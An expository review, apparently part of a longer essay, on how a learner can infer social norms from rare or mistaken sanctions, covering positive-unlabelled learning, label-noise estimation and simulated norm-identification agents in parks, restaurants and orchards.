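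If the newcomer can assume that detection is equally likely everywhere, shouts spread evenly over the park suggest a general norm with weak enforcement, and shouts concentrated by the fountain suggest a local norm. But if a gardener works by the fountain and shouts at every litterer within earshot, the general norm produces the same record as the local one, including the location of each shout.

In *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026), the probability that a case of a given kind gets a label is the probability that it is positive times its *propensity*, the probability that a positive case of that kind gets a label. The newcomer observes only the product. If a tenth of the littering on the lawn draws shouts, the norm might cover all of it with a propensity of 0.1, or half of it with a propensity of 0.2, and a longer record would not show which is true.

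According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), the usual assumptions all attribute as many missing labels as possible to infrequent labelling rather than to a small positive class. A newcomer who follows this policy assumes the broadest norm that fits and attributes the absence of sanctions to weak enforcement. This is cautious, but it isn't evidence that the norm is broad, and if the norm is narrow the newcomer will walk to the bin unnecessarily.

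A newcomer who only wants to avoid being shouted at may not care about the difference, since staying away from the fountain while holding a wrapper is enough under either norm. The difference matters when the gardener moves to another part of the park, or when someone asks the newcomer what the rule is.

### When detection depends on place or time

People notice littering on an open lawn more often than littering behind the bushes, and wardens don't work at night, so the punished violations are a biased sample of all violations. Suppose that half of the 200 litterers are on the lawn, where 18 per cent get a shout, and half are behind the bushes, where 2 per cent do. That makes 20 shouts and r = 0.1, as before, but 18 of the 20 are on the lawn. Elkan and Noto's estimate averages the predicted rates over the punished cases, so it gives (18 × 0.18 + 2 × 0.02)/20 = 0.164, well above the true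 rate of 0.1.

Dividing by this estimate gives littering on the lawn a 110 per cent probability of being a violation, which is impossible and shows that something is wrong. Littering behind the bushes gets a probability of 12 per cent, so the newcomer would probably decide that it is allowed. A newcomer with fixed assumptions of R = 0.1 and F = 0.01 makes the same mistake, because 2 per cent is below the cut-off of 4 per cent.

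Angluin and Laird show that errors of this kind can mislead a learner even when most labels are correct. Their example has only two kinds of case, which can be pictured as littering in a park, with 90 per cent of it on the lawn and 10 per cent behind the bushes. The norm forbids both, but the labels are wrong for 48 per cent of the cases on the lawn and 60 per cent of those behind the bushes. The true rule then disagrees with 49.2 per cent of the labels, while a rule that exempts the bushes disagrees with 47.2 per cent. A learner that minimises disagreements therefore chooses the wrong rule, however many visits it sees.

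Recent work on positive-unlabelled learning still relies heavily on the assumption of equal detection, though researchers know it often fails. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) calls the assumption standard. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) calls it the most widely used constraint and the most restrictive, and *A proposal for PU classification under Non-SCAR using clustering and logistic model* (2026) says it doesn't hold in many practical applications. *PUATE* (2025), which estimates treatment effects from similar data, warns that Elkan and Noto's estimator may no longer be valid when labels are not missing at random.

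Bekker and Davis point out that a learner who understands how labels come about can correct for unequal detection. If the newcomer knows that bystanders see nine times as much of the lawn as of the bushes, a general norm would explain a shout rate of 18 per cent on the lawn and 2 per cent in the bushes. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) shows that a learner can identify error rates that vary from case to case, which researchers usually regard as impossible, after separating out the features that drive the errors. It assumes that the remaining features determine the true label and have no part in the noise. In the park, the newcomer would have to know that place affects only who sees the littering and not whether it is forbidden, which rules out a norm about the fountain from the start.

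The newcomer can sometimes rank acts without knowing any error rates. People may be more likely to shout at flagrant violations than at borderline ones. Bekker and Davis show that if the chance of a label rises steadily with how clearly positive a case is, then ranking cases by how often they are labelled also ranks them by how likely they are to be positive. The newcomer would learn that dumping a bag of rubbish is more likely to be forbidden than dropping a crumb, but not where the boundary between permitted and forbidden acts is.

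### Learning the rates from the record

Most methods for learning from noisy labels require the error rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), which proposes a method that doesn't, says that earlier work either assumed the rates were known or estimated them using extra assumptions, clean labels or several noisy labels for the same case. A newcomer learning the park's norms from sanctions has much the same options.

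One remedy is to estimate the rates together with the norm. Instead of fixing r, the rate at which violations are punished, the newcomer can start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose the rate of mistaken punishment, f, is known to be 0.01, and 10 of 100 litterers are shouted at. A newcomer who knew that r was 0.1 would reach odds of about 1.9 million to 1 for the norm. One who started out unsure of r would reach about 140,000 to 1, which still strongly favours the norm. One who was certain that r was 0.98 would reach odds of less than 1 to 10¹³² on the same evidence, which all but rules the norm out.

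When f is unknown as well, the newcomer needs some kinds of act as reference points. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, prove that an error rate can't exceed the observed probability of the corresponding label for any kind of case. In the park, f can be no higher than the lowest sanction rate among all kinds of visit, and r can be no lower than the highest. The bounds are exact if at least one kind of visit always complies with the norms and at least one always violates them. In practice the newcomer also needs to observe many visits of each kind. If only five people have ever fed the ducks and one of them was shouted at, the apparent rate is 20 per cent, but five visits provide very little evidence about r.

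Without such reference points, many combinations of rates and norms fit the same record. The park's sanction rates of 10 per cent for litterers and 2 per cent for everyone else fit r = 0.1, f = 0.02 and a ban on littering. They fit equally well with r = 0.2, f = 0.01 and some other norm that 47 per cent of the litterers and 5 per cent of the others broke. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) notes more generally that, even when the errors depend only on the true class, the error rates are not identifiable without further structural assumptions.

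*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) aims to estimate the error rates from noisy samples alone. It assumes that the errors depend only on the true class, and that each label is more probable for its own class than for any other. With two classes, the second assumption reduces to r > f, which allows rare enforcement. The first assumption rules out the cases of the bushes and the absent warden, although the paper notes that methods based on it have worked in practice even where the noise may vary from case to case.

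Another option is to use trusted cases, where the newcomer already knows whether someone broke a norm. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) notes that the error rates could be computed directly from the true labels. Since these are usually unavailable, it trains a model on a subset of the data presumed clean and uses the model's predictions in place of the true labels. A newcomer in the park might know from a sign that dogs must be on a lead, and count how many owners of loose dogs are shouted at. A hundred such cases would be enough to estimate a rate of 0.1 to within about 6 percentage points.

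This helps with littering only if people enforce the two norms about equally often. If half of the owners of loose dogs are shouted at, the newcomer will assume R = 0.5 for litter too. The cut-off is then 0.15, so the newcomer will miss a litter norm that people enforce a tenth of the time. Trusted cases must also come from the same places and times as the others, for the same reasons that punished cases are a biased sample.

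The last option is to watch several people who sanction independently. Suppose the same three bystanders see every act, and each decides independently whether to shout. Acts that draw two or three shouts are much more likely to be violations than acts that draw one, and the learner can use the pattern of agreement to estimate how reliable each bystander is. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that three noisy labels are enough to identify the error rates if the labels are independent given the true label. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that two are not enough.

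Two bystanders each have a punishment rate and a false-sanction rate, so with the violation share v there are five unknowns. The four possible combinations of shouting and silence give only three independent frequencies, which are too few to determine all five. With three bystanders, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies. The newcomer still has to assume that shouts are more common after violations, because otherwise the same frequencies would fit equally well with violations and compliant acts swapped.

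When enforcement is rare, this remedy needs many observations. If each bystander shouts at a tenth of violations and v = 0.2, all three shout at about one act in 5,000. The remedy also assumes that the bystanders act independently, but in a park one shout may encourage the next. And if none of the three can see behind the bushes, they will all stay silent about littering there, whatever the norm is. The newcomer would then learn that littering is forbidden only in plain view.

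## Simulated agents that count the events before sanctions

A newcomer could ignore the error rates and count what people did just before someone punished them. If littering comes before most of the shouts in the park, it is probably the offence, whether enforcement is strict or lax. *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) describes simulated agents that work this way. Their algorithm identifies prohibitions, and the group later wrote another for obligations. *Mechanisms for norm emergence and norm identification in multi-agent societies* (Savarimuthu, 2011) combines both in one agent design. One algorithm is harmed most by missed violations, and the other by mistaken sanctions.

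### Counting acts before a shout

The agent keeps a record of recent events. When it sees B shout at A, it stores A's last few acts (three, in the published examples) as an *event episode*. It then calculates the share of its episodes that contain each act and each ordered series of acts. Any act or series whose share reaches the *norm identification threshold*, which the agent sets between 0 and 100 per cent, becomes a candidate norm. The agent then asks a neighbour about the candidates one at a time and adopts those that the neighbour confirms.

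*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* works through an example with ten episodes. Eating and littering both occur in all ten, and moving occurs in four. With a threshold of 50, the candidates are eating, littering, eating followed by littering, and littering followed by eating. Lowering the threshold to 25 adds moving and one longer series. Raising it from 50 to 100 removes only the series in which littering is followed by eating, so eating and littering are still tied.

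The same thing happened in a simulated park with 50 agents who never littered, 46 who did, and 4 punishers who shouted at litterers with some probability. One agent had seven candidate norms at a threshold of 25, five at 50 and three at 100. The three at 100 were eating, littering, and eating followed by littering, although the punishers objected only to littering. All the scores were multiples of a quarter, so the agent may have used as few as four episodes.

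The algorithm can't correct this mistake because it keeps only the episodes that end in a sanction, so it discards those in which a visitor ate, used the bin and heard no shout.

Savarimuthu and colleagues tried to reduce such false candidates by removing very common events before counting. If moving makes up three quarters of the events in the park, for example, it is unlikely to be the offence. This step would also remove a forbidden act if enough people did it, and the later version of the algorithm leaves it out. The step also didn't remove eating, which nobody punished. In their run, eating scored 100 and littering only 50, possibly because some littering happened too early to fall within the episode. At a threshold of 100, eating was the only candidate left.

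### Missed and mistaken sanctions in the park

The agent counts only events that come before a sanction, so it never counts violations that go unpunished. If punishers shout only at litterers, littering comes before every shout, whether they punish all litterers or one in a hundred. Weak enforcement only makes the agent take longer to collect its episodes.

*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* includes a simulation with weak enforcement, in which 50 agents move between four parks. Two of the agents punish littering 25 per cent of the time, and two punish eating 5 per cent of the time. Agents identified both norms in parks where both kinds of punisher were present. One observer entered such a park at time step 177 and identified the norm against littering first, which the paper attributes to littering being punished more often. The observer had identified both norms by time step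 250.

The sanctions may explain little of this apparent success in learning norms that people enforce only 5 per cent of the time. In the earlier simulation, eating came before every shout even though nobody punished it. If that was also true here, eating would be a candidate violation in every park, and the agents would learn from their neighbours' answers whether it was forbidden.

Mistaken sanctions do more damage, because each one adds an episode that doesn't contain the offence. With violation share v, punishment rate r and false-sanction rate f, littering occurs in a share vr / [vr + (1 − v)f] of the episodes. Writing the threshold t as a fraction, littering reaches it only if

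r ≥ [t/(1 − t)] × [(1 − v)/v] × f.

The table shows the punishment rate this requires when f = 0.02. (The formula and the table are illustrations, not results from the papers.)

| Threshold | v = 0.2 | v = 0.05 | v = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.38 | impossible |
| 80 | 0.32 | impossible | impossible |
| 100 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

A norm is harder for this agent to find when the group obeys it more closely. At a threshold of 50, the agent can find the litter norm in a park where a fifth of visitors litter and a tenth of the litterers are shouted at. If only one visitor in a hundred litters, it can't find the norm even if the punishers catch every litterer. A thousand visits would then produce 10 deserved shouts and about 20 mistaken ones.

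A calibrated learner doesn't have this problem. With r = 0.1 and f = 0.02, it needs to see about 55 acts of littering, so if people litter less, it just has to wait longer. Cranefield and colleagues, who later proposed a Bayesian learner, note more generally that methods based on violations fail where people mostly comply.

The algorithm also tends to pick out common innocent acts. If shouts fell at random, an act that half of all visitors do would come before about half of the shouts, enough to reach a threshold of 50. In the thousand visits of the earlier table, eating comes before 72 per cent of the shouts and littering before only 56 per cent, so a threshold of 60 or 70 would keep eating and drop littering.

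Real norms can dilute each other in the same way. Suppose a park has three norms that people break on separate visits, and breaking each one draws the same number of shouts. Each offence then comes before only a third of the shouts, so none reaches a threshold of 50%.

All of these shares are for a long record. If an agent in the park with a thousand visits had only four episodes to learn from, there would be nearly a one in four chance that fewer than two of them involved littering. The agent would then miss the norm, even though littering's true share is above 50 per cent.

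An agent can change its threshold. In *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, the threshold starts at 50, rises by 5 points while the agent's norms are stable, and falls by 5 when the agent finds none. Lowering the threshold may eventually let the agent find a diluted norm, but it also lets in many other candidates. With v = 0.01, r = 0.1 and f = 0.02, littering comes before only about 5 per cent of the shouts. By the time the threshold is low enough to include littering, the list will contain most of the things visitors ordinarily do.

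### The missing tip

Counting the acts before a sanction can't directly reveal an obligation, because the offence is a failure to act. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, in *A data mining approach to identify obligation norms in agent societies*, use the example of an auction whose winner is supposed to pay. Their agent looks for a recurring series of acts, such as bidding and then winning, in the episodes with a sanction. It then finds the episodes without a sanction that contain the same series and checks what else people did in them. If nearly everyone who won without being punished had also paid, paying becomes a candidate obligation.

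The group tested a later version in a simulated restaurant with 25 customers who tip, 21 who don't, and 4 waiters who punish non-tippers with some probability. The agent finds that the punished customers all paid and left. It then counts how many of the unpunished customers who paid and left also tipped in between. The algorithm has one threshold for the sequence of paying and leaving in sanctioned episodes and another for the extra act, tipping, in unsanctioned ones.

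Missed violations matter here because a non-tipper who escapes punishment joins the unsanctioned episodes. Each one makes tipping look less like the thing that keeps people out of trouble. If all customers visit equally often and the waiters never punish a tipper, the share of tippers in this comparison set is

25 / [25 + 21(1 − r)].

The next table gives the punishment rate required for tipping to reach each threshold. These figures are again illustrations; none of the restaurant experiments measured how identification changes with the waiters' punishment rate.

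| Threshold for the extra act | Punishment rate needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | any rate above zero |
| 60 | 0.21 |
| 70 | 0.49 |
| 80 | 0.70 |
| 90 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 1 |

One experiment used a threshold of 80, at which the waiters have to punish about 70 per cent of non-tippers. At a threshold of 100, a single customer who leaves no tip and hears no complaint eliminates the norm.

A threshold of 50 is too low to tell an obligation from a popular habit here, because 54 per cent of these customers tip whether or not anyone punishes the rest. At that threshold, a few stray shouts at departing customers would make tipping a candidate obligation even in a restaurant where it was voluntary. The agent needs a threshold above the share of people who would do the act anyway, but the required punishment rate starts to climb there.

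High compliance makes obligations easier to find but prohibitions harder. If 95 per cent of customers tipped, tipping would pass an 80 per cent threshold at any punishment rate, provided there were some sanctions to start from. But ordering coffee would also pass if 95 per cent of customers did it.

Mistaken sanctions have little effect. If the waiters also shouted at 2 per cent of the tippers, the punishment rate needed for a threshold of 80 would rise from 0.70 to 0.71. Tippers who are shouted at have still paid and left, so the agent looks for the same series of events in the sanctioned episodes.

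An agent with a short record may find the norm by luck. At r = 0.5, tippers make up 70 per cent of the comparison set, below a threshold of 80 per cent. An agent that compares only five episodes would see tips in at least four of them a little over half the time. An agent that compares fifty would see tips in at least forty of them less than a tenth of the time. More evidence makes this agent less likely to find a real norm, as it does for the newcomer who assumes too high a punishment rate.

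In the simulations, agents that remembered more, or could see further across the restaurant, identified the tipping norm sooner. An agent with a fixed memory of five iterations took 99 rounds of inference to find it, while one that could lengthen its memory after a failure took 28. More evidence would help if the waiters were strict enough for tipping to pass the threshold, but a memory of five iterations may also be too short to hold a whole meal, let alone a meal and a sanction.

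Lower thresholds allow for more missed violations, but produce much longer lists of candidates. With both thresholds at 100, the agent generated 9 candidates. Lowering one threshold to 50 gave 35 or 37, depending on which one, and lowering both gave 57.

An agent that looks for both prohibitions and obligations can also suspect permitted actions when a sanction is for failing to do something. If a waiter shouts at a customer who has eaten, paid and left without tipping, the prohibition algorithm would list eating, paying and leaving as possible offences. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* suggests looking for obligations first to avoid these false candidates, but leaves this to future work.

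### When the sanctions stop

The agents repeat their counts from time to time and delete any norm that they no longer find. In one restaurant experiment, the agents checked their norms every 50 iterations. The waiters stopped punishing at iteration 300 and started again at 600. The agents began to lose the tipping norm around iteration 400, and by 500 none of them had it. The last of them relearned it at iteration 850.

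Deleting the norm was reasonable here, because the waiters had stopped enforcing it. But the agents would also have deleted it if the waiters had stayed strict and every customer had started to tip, because neither algorithm has anything to count without sanctions.

An agent could often tell from its own record whether the shouting has stopped because enforcement has ended or because everyone has started to comply. Customers will still be leaving without a tip only if enforcement has ended. An agent could therefore keep a norm while it sees no violations and begin to doubt it when violations go unpunished. The published agents store the events they would need for this, but they don't use them when they recheck a norm.

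Enforcement can leave a park without violations. In another simulation from *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, only one of two parks had punishers, and agents chose between the parks based on how well they did in each. By iteration 160, the litterers had moved to the park without punishers. A newcomer to the other park would then see no littering and hear no shouts, so the algorithm would identify no norm, even though the punishers were still there.

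Rare enforcement also leads agents to delete norms by chance. Suppose an agent sees ten violations between checks. If the punishment rate is 25 per cent, there is a 6 per cent chance that all ten go unpunished. At 5 per cent, the chance is 60 per cent, so the agent would repeatedly delete and relearn the norm. For a calibrated learner with r = 0.05 and f = 0.01, ten unpunished violations lower the odds that the norm exists by only about a third.

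Agents do better if they remember norms from places they have visited. In an experiment where they moved between parks, an average of 77 per cent knew the norm when they kept such a memory, and 47 per cent when they didn't. A returning agent could ask whether the old norm still held instead of counting events again. Memory is less useful when the punishers move too, because the norms may change while the agent is away.

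### Asking a neighbour

Agents rely on their neighbours to decide between candidates that the count can't separate, such as eating and littering when both score 100. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* compares two ways of doing this in the park with 100 agents. It took 91 iterations for every agent to identify the norm when only the four punishers could confirm it, and 7 when any agent that already had the norm could. These figures come from a single sample run. The second way is faster because most neighbours aren't punishers, and each agent that learns the norm can confirm it for others. In the restaurant, agents also identified the norm faster when they asked more neighbours.

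The faster method depends on hearsay. At first only the punishers can confirm a norm, and everyone else passes on what they have heard. This works if the punishers are right and honest, but an agent that adopts a false norm can confirm it for its neighbours just as quickly.

Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test false positives and false negatives, such as those a rogue agent would cause by punishing random acts. They expect verification to deal with the problem, because punishers can explain what they were punishing. That would help if an honest punisher had shouted at the wrong person. It is less likely to help with a rogue, who may confirm whatever the newcomer asks about. In the published procedure a single yes is enough, so if one punisher in five is a rogue, a newcomer who asks one at random has a one in five chance of relying on a rogue's answer. Asking three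 different punishers and following the majority would reduce this risk.

Asking also can't recover a norm that the count has missed, because the agent asks only about its candidates. Asking can therefore improve precision but not recall. In the park where one visitor in a hundred litters, littering never reaches a threshold of 50, so the agent never asks about it, even if every neighbour would answer honestly.

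The obvious remedy is to set a low threshold and ask more questions. With seven candidates this takes few questions, but the restaurant agent, with 57, would have to ask its neighbours many. If the threshold is low enough, the newcomer asks about nearly everything it has seen, and counting does little more than set the order of the questions.

*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* gives two reasons for a newcomer to count events even though its neighbours know the norms. A neighbour asked for all the norms might recite a long list, most of it irrelevant to what the newcomer wants to do. The neighbour might also lie, and a newcomer who already has a few candidate norms is harder to mislead. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't solve the problem of lying, since a neighbour can also lie when asked about a particular candidate.

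The paper mentions two alternatives for future work. Software agents that act for people could ask those people which of their candidate norms were real. Or the newcomer could break a suspected norm on purpose and see what happens, which requires no trust in anyone but works well only when enforcement is strict. If one in ten acts of littering in the park is punished, the newcomer would have to litter seven times to have an even chance of being shouted at.

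## Simulated agents that weigh sanctions with Bayes' rule

The learner that Cranefield and colleagues proposed in 2016 applies Bayes' rule to two kinds of evidence, the sanctions that people receive and the routes they choose. It uses cases where people kept a rule or broke it unpunished, which an agent ignores if it looks for prohibitions by counting what came before each sanction.

### Norms about routes

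The agents travel through a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. On a map of the park, for example, the points could be the gate, the fountain, the pond and the benches. The observer sees which points a traveller passes and where, if anywhere, somebody sanctions them. It also has to know the traveller's destination and the available routes, perhaps from something like a public timetable. Without this information, it may have to assume that other travellers plan as it does.

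The norms come in three kinds, each of which can be an obligation or a prohibition:

- visit a certain point, or never visit it ("keep out of the rose garden");
- after one point, go straight to another, or don't ("from the gate, go to the fountain next");
- after one point, visit another at some later stage, or never do ("once past the fountain, stay away from the pond").

The observer considers every norm of these kinds that the map allows. For each one, it tracks the odds that the norm holds against the hypothesis that there are no norms. Odds are easier to use here than probabilities because several candidates may hold at the same time or amount to the same rule, so their probabilities need not add up to 1.

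Three fixed probabilities determine how sanctions change the odds: p_obs, that somebody sees a violation; p_sanc, that whoever sees it sanctions it; and p_pun, that somebody punishes the traveller at any step for reasons unrelated to norms. So f is p_pun, and the punishment rate is

r = p_pun + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc.

In the experiments, p_obs and p_sanc are both 0.99 and p_pun is 0.01, so r is 0.98. When a step breaks a candidate norm, a sanction therefore multiplies the norm's odds by 98, and the absence of a sanction divides them by about 50.

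With Bayes' rule, sanctions for breaking one real norm don't weaken the evidence for another, whereas they do when an agent counts. For example, shouts at cyclists don't lower the odds of a norm against littering. But the observer judges each norm as if it were the only one. If a step breaks two candidate norms, a sanction at that step raises the odds of both by the full amount, even though either norm alone would explain it.

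### What the choice of route adds

The observer assumes that each traveller decides to obey the norms with probability p. An obedient traveller picks at random from the routes that break no norm. Any other traveller picks at random from all the routes. Suppose K routes lead to the destination and m of them comply with a candidate norm. Seeing a traveller take a compliant route multiplies the norm's odds by pK/m + (1 − p), and seeing one take a forbidden route multiplies them by 1 − p.

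In the earlier example, travellers go from a to d through either b or c, and the norm forbids going through b. If p is 0.99, each traveller who goes through c nearly doubles the odds that the norm exists, and each one who goes through b divides them by 100. Compliance is stronger evidence for a norm that rules out more routes. A single compliant journey would multiply the odds by almost 10 if only one route in ten complied with the norm, but by only 1.1 if nine in ten did.

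The two kinds of evidence can also work against each other. When someone goes through b and is sanctioned, the sanction multiplies the odds that b is forbidden by 98, but the choice of route divides them by 100, so the odds hardly change. The choice of route counts this heavily because the observer expects nearly everyone to obey a prohibition.

### Experiments with strict enforcement

Cranefield and colleagues tested the learner on a random graph of 35 points and repeated each experiment 50 times. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021) later reused the test in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* and reported that it had 1,932 candidate norms, seven of them real.

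After each journey, the observer ranked the candidates and, in nearly every run, obeyed the top 18, even if their odds were worse than the odds of there being no norm. Cranefield and colleagues call this acting conservatively. The observer would obey 18 candidates even in a society with no norms, so the experiments don't test whether it can tell that any norm exists.

They compared the learner with the counting method of Savarimuthu and colleagues. The table gives precision and recall after 20 journeys, as percentages. Both are based on the routes that the learner would take, not on its list of rules.

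| Journeys on which travellers ignored the norms | Bayesian precision | Bayesian recall | Counting precision | Counting recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64.8 | 95.5 | 45.0 | 5.2 |
| 30% | 67.4 | 85.1 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| 60% | 62.3 | 81.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 56.8 | 74.2 | 0 | 0 |

Cranefield and colleagues call the first column the probability of violation. Cranefield and Dhiman call it the rate of non-normative behaviour, which is more exact because a traveller who ignores the norms may still comply by chance.

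Sanctions probably contributed little to the results in the top row. If travellers ignore the norms on 1 per cent of journeys, about four in five 20-journey records contain no violation to punish. Precision was already 62.6 per cent after one journey and barely improved over the other 19, while recall rose from 43 to 96 per cent. The observer mostly learned to drop imaginary norms that would have forbidden routes people were taking, and about a third of its own routes still broke a real norm.

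The shape of the graph may explain this. Cranefield and Dhiman mention that it was a tree, in which only one route joins any two points unless travellers double back. If travellers had no choice of route, K and m would both be 1 and a compliant journey would leave the odds unchanged, so routes could only count against a norm.

In the bottom row, travellers ignore the norms completely, so an observer that knows this can learn only from the sanctions, not from the travellers' routes. It still reached a precision of 57 per cent and a recall of 74 per cent, but with a punishment rate of 0.98.

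The counting method did badly throughout, and did worse as violations became more common, even though it depends on violations. Cranefield and colleagues say that the rival methods inferred many more norms than theirs and so ruled out nearly every permitted route. This is true of another method they tested, which looks for points that travellers always visit or always avoid. It inferred 25 to 30 norms and scored zero from the fifth journey on. It is not true of the counting method, which inferred between 8 and 17 norms on average after 20 journeys, fewer than the Bayesian learner's 18. Its poor results must therefore come from which norms it inferred. It tends to mistake common innocent acts for violations. Here those would include passing through busy junctions, and a learner that avoids a busy junction can complete few journeys.

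Cranefield and colleagues also warn that the methods they compare can express different norms, and that the real norms came from the language their own learner uses. They consider the comparison valid because they scored conduct, not the wording of rules. Scoring conduct removes part of their learner's advantage, but an agent whose method can't express a norm will also have trouble obeying it.

The paper contradicts itself about how sanctions affect recall. In a separate experiment, travellers ignored the norms on 30 per cent of journeys, and the observer learned with sanctions in some runs and without them in others. The results section reports that sanctions improved precision but lowered recall, possibly because baseless punishments led the observer to avoid permitted routes. According to the conclusion, however, sanctions substantially improve recall. The table doesn't show which account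 is right, because the observer saw sanctions in every run it covers.

None of these experiments tests rare enforcement. Cranefield and colleagues varied how often travellers ignored the norms, but they always set both the chance that a violation was seen and the chance that a seen violation was sanctioned at 0.99. A learner that assumes these values and relies only on evidence from sanctions will miss any norm that people enforce less than about 46 per cent of the time. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the test with rarer sanctions.

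### Compliance when sanctions are scarce

The model itself suggests what would happen. Suppose again that travellers can go through b or c, that there is a norm against b, and that r = 0.1 and f = 0.01. The observer knows these rates and how often travellers ignore norms. It starts from even odds and stops at 99 to 1. The table gives the approximate number of journeys it needs to see. (This table and the other calculations about b and c are illustrations, not results from the papers.)

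| Journeys on which travellers ignore the norm | From routes alone | From sanctions alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 6,400 | 7 |
| 25% | 15 | 250 | 14 |
| 50% | 35 | 130 | 28 |
| 75% | 145 | 85 | 54 |
| 100% | never | 64 | 64 |

When most travellers obey the norm, the observer needs almost no sanctions to learn it, because seeing seven in a row avoid b is enough. Sanctions become the better source of evidence only when most travellers ignore the norm, which also gives the group more violations to punish.

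Evidence from travellers' routes can compensate for a wrong assumption about enforcement. If the observer expects r = 0.98 when the true rate is 0.1, unpunished violations count heavily against the norm. The observer will still infer the norm if travellers ignore it on fewer than about 22 per cent of journeys. Above that, the unpunished violations outweigh the evidence from compliance.

All of this depends on knowing what people would do without the norm. The observer assumes that they would choose b and c equally often. If there is no norm but 95 per cent of travellers prefer c because it has a view of the pond, there is about a 70 per cent chance that the first seven will all go through c, in which case the observer will conclude that b is forbidden. With p = 0.99, it will eventually mistake any habit shared by more than 87 per cent of travellers for a norm.

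The absence of sanctions could correct the mistake, since nobody would shout at the people who go through b. But at r = 0.1, the observer needs to see about 64 journeys through b to rule out a norm from sanction evidence alone, the same number as for acts of littering. If only 5 per cent of travellers go that way, the observer has to watch nearly 1,300 journeys in total. The observer can therefore learn a pattern quickly from compliance, but when enforcement is rare, still needs a long time to learn whether anyone minds when people depart from it.

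### Learning norms without any sanctions

An observer can learn norms better if it knows what other agents want. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that look for behaviour that self-interest doesn't explain. If an agent walks past a ripe apple on someone else's land without taking it, it gives up a reward, and a norm against taking other people's apples would explain why. The learner works out how valuable each action would be to an agent that followed a given norm, and treats more valuable actions as more probable. It then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief in the norm.

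The agents live in a simulated orchard beside a river. They want apples, which grow back faster when other apples are nearby and more slowly when the river is dirty. Three experienced agents, a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian", follow up to five norms. For example, the cleaner must clean the river when it gets too dirty, and the farmer must pay the cleaner in apples. One newcomer watches for 300 steps and considers 68 candidate norms. It gives each an initial probability of 5 per cent and accepts those that reach 95 per cent. No agent punishes another, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built the agents to want to comply with the norms they believe in.

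Averaged over 13 runs with five real norms, the newcomer had found 25 per cent of them after 75 steps and 83 per cent after 300. Over the same period its precision fell from 47 to 32 per cent. With only one real norm, it ended with a recall of 57 per cent and a precision of 6 per cent. These averages imply that it accepted roughly nine false norms in either case. (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan score the list of rules and not conduct, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Cranefield and colleagues.)

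Some of the false norms came from situations that never occurred. Because the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, nobody ever moved when more than 55 per cent of it was dirty, and the newcomer decided that moving was forbidden then. Others overlapped with each other or with real norms. A rule that applies when the river is more than 30 per cent dirty also applies whenever it is more than 40 per cent dirty. The newcomer updates each norm separately, as the 2016 learner does, so accepting one rule doesn't make it less likely to accept another that explains the same behaviour.

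The newcomer also missed a real norm because it was hard to follow. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to pay, and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average confidence in the obligation to pay was only 0.4. A sanction would help by showing that somebody expected the payment. At r = 0.1 and f = 0.01, one reprimand of a farmer who hadn't paid would raise a confidence of 0.4 to about 0.87.

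Norms can also disappear when agents learn them only from compliance. In another experiment, six agents died in turn and newcomers replaced them. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot its obligations even when they lived for 600 steps. Each obligation applied to only one role, so a newcomer had at most one agent to learn it from. The agents also chose again every ten steps which norms to follow, in proportion to their belief in them, and often abandoned an obligation halfway through, which left their successors even less compliance to observe.

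Three learners started with no norms and came to agree on some, as each tried out possible norms and the others took its behaviour as evidence. Many of these norms were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) names nonfunctional and even irrational norms as a weakness of this approach, and adjusts how fast agents update their beliefs. Slower updating might prevent hasty conclusions, but agents still couldn't tell whether others avoid something because they object to it or because they are copying one another.

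Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding sanctions, which would provide both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply. Their own agents don't need sanctions to motivate them, because their designers built in a motive to comply. In a group where people comply mainly to avoid punishment, rare enforcement may also reduce compliance, and a newcomer would then lose evidence from both sanctions and compliance.

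### Noisy behaviour

Cranefield and Dhiman tested how disobedience affects a learner that relies on compliance. Their method starts with a random rule, repeatedly replaces parts of it, and tends to keep changes that explain the observed behaviour better, so it doesn't need a finite list of candidate rules. It is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that explore possibilities by a guided random walk. On the 2016 test, when travellers ignored the norms on 1 per cent of journeys, the method was slightly more precise than the older learner but had lower recall. At 30 per cent, it did somewhat worse on both measures.

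Cranefield and Dhiman then used it to watch a simulated robot arm clear blocks from part of a table. The norm was that after putting a red block in zone 1, the robot had to put the next block in zone 2, except that square blocks could always go in zone 3. Nobody sanctioned the robot. They varied how often the robot ignored the norm, from 0 to 55 per cent of the time, and ran three trials at each level.

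When the robot ignored the true norm less than about a quarter of the time, that norm or an equivalent one usually explained the behaviour best. When the robot ignored it more often, the hypothesis that there was no norm sometimes ranked first. That hypothesis had the advantage of a prior probability of 0.5, whereas a rule as complicated as the true one started with a very small probability.

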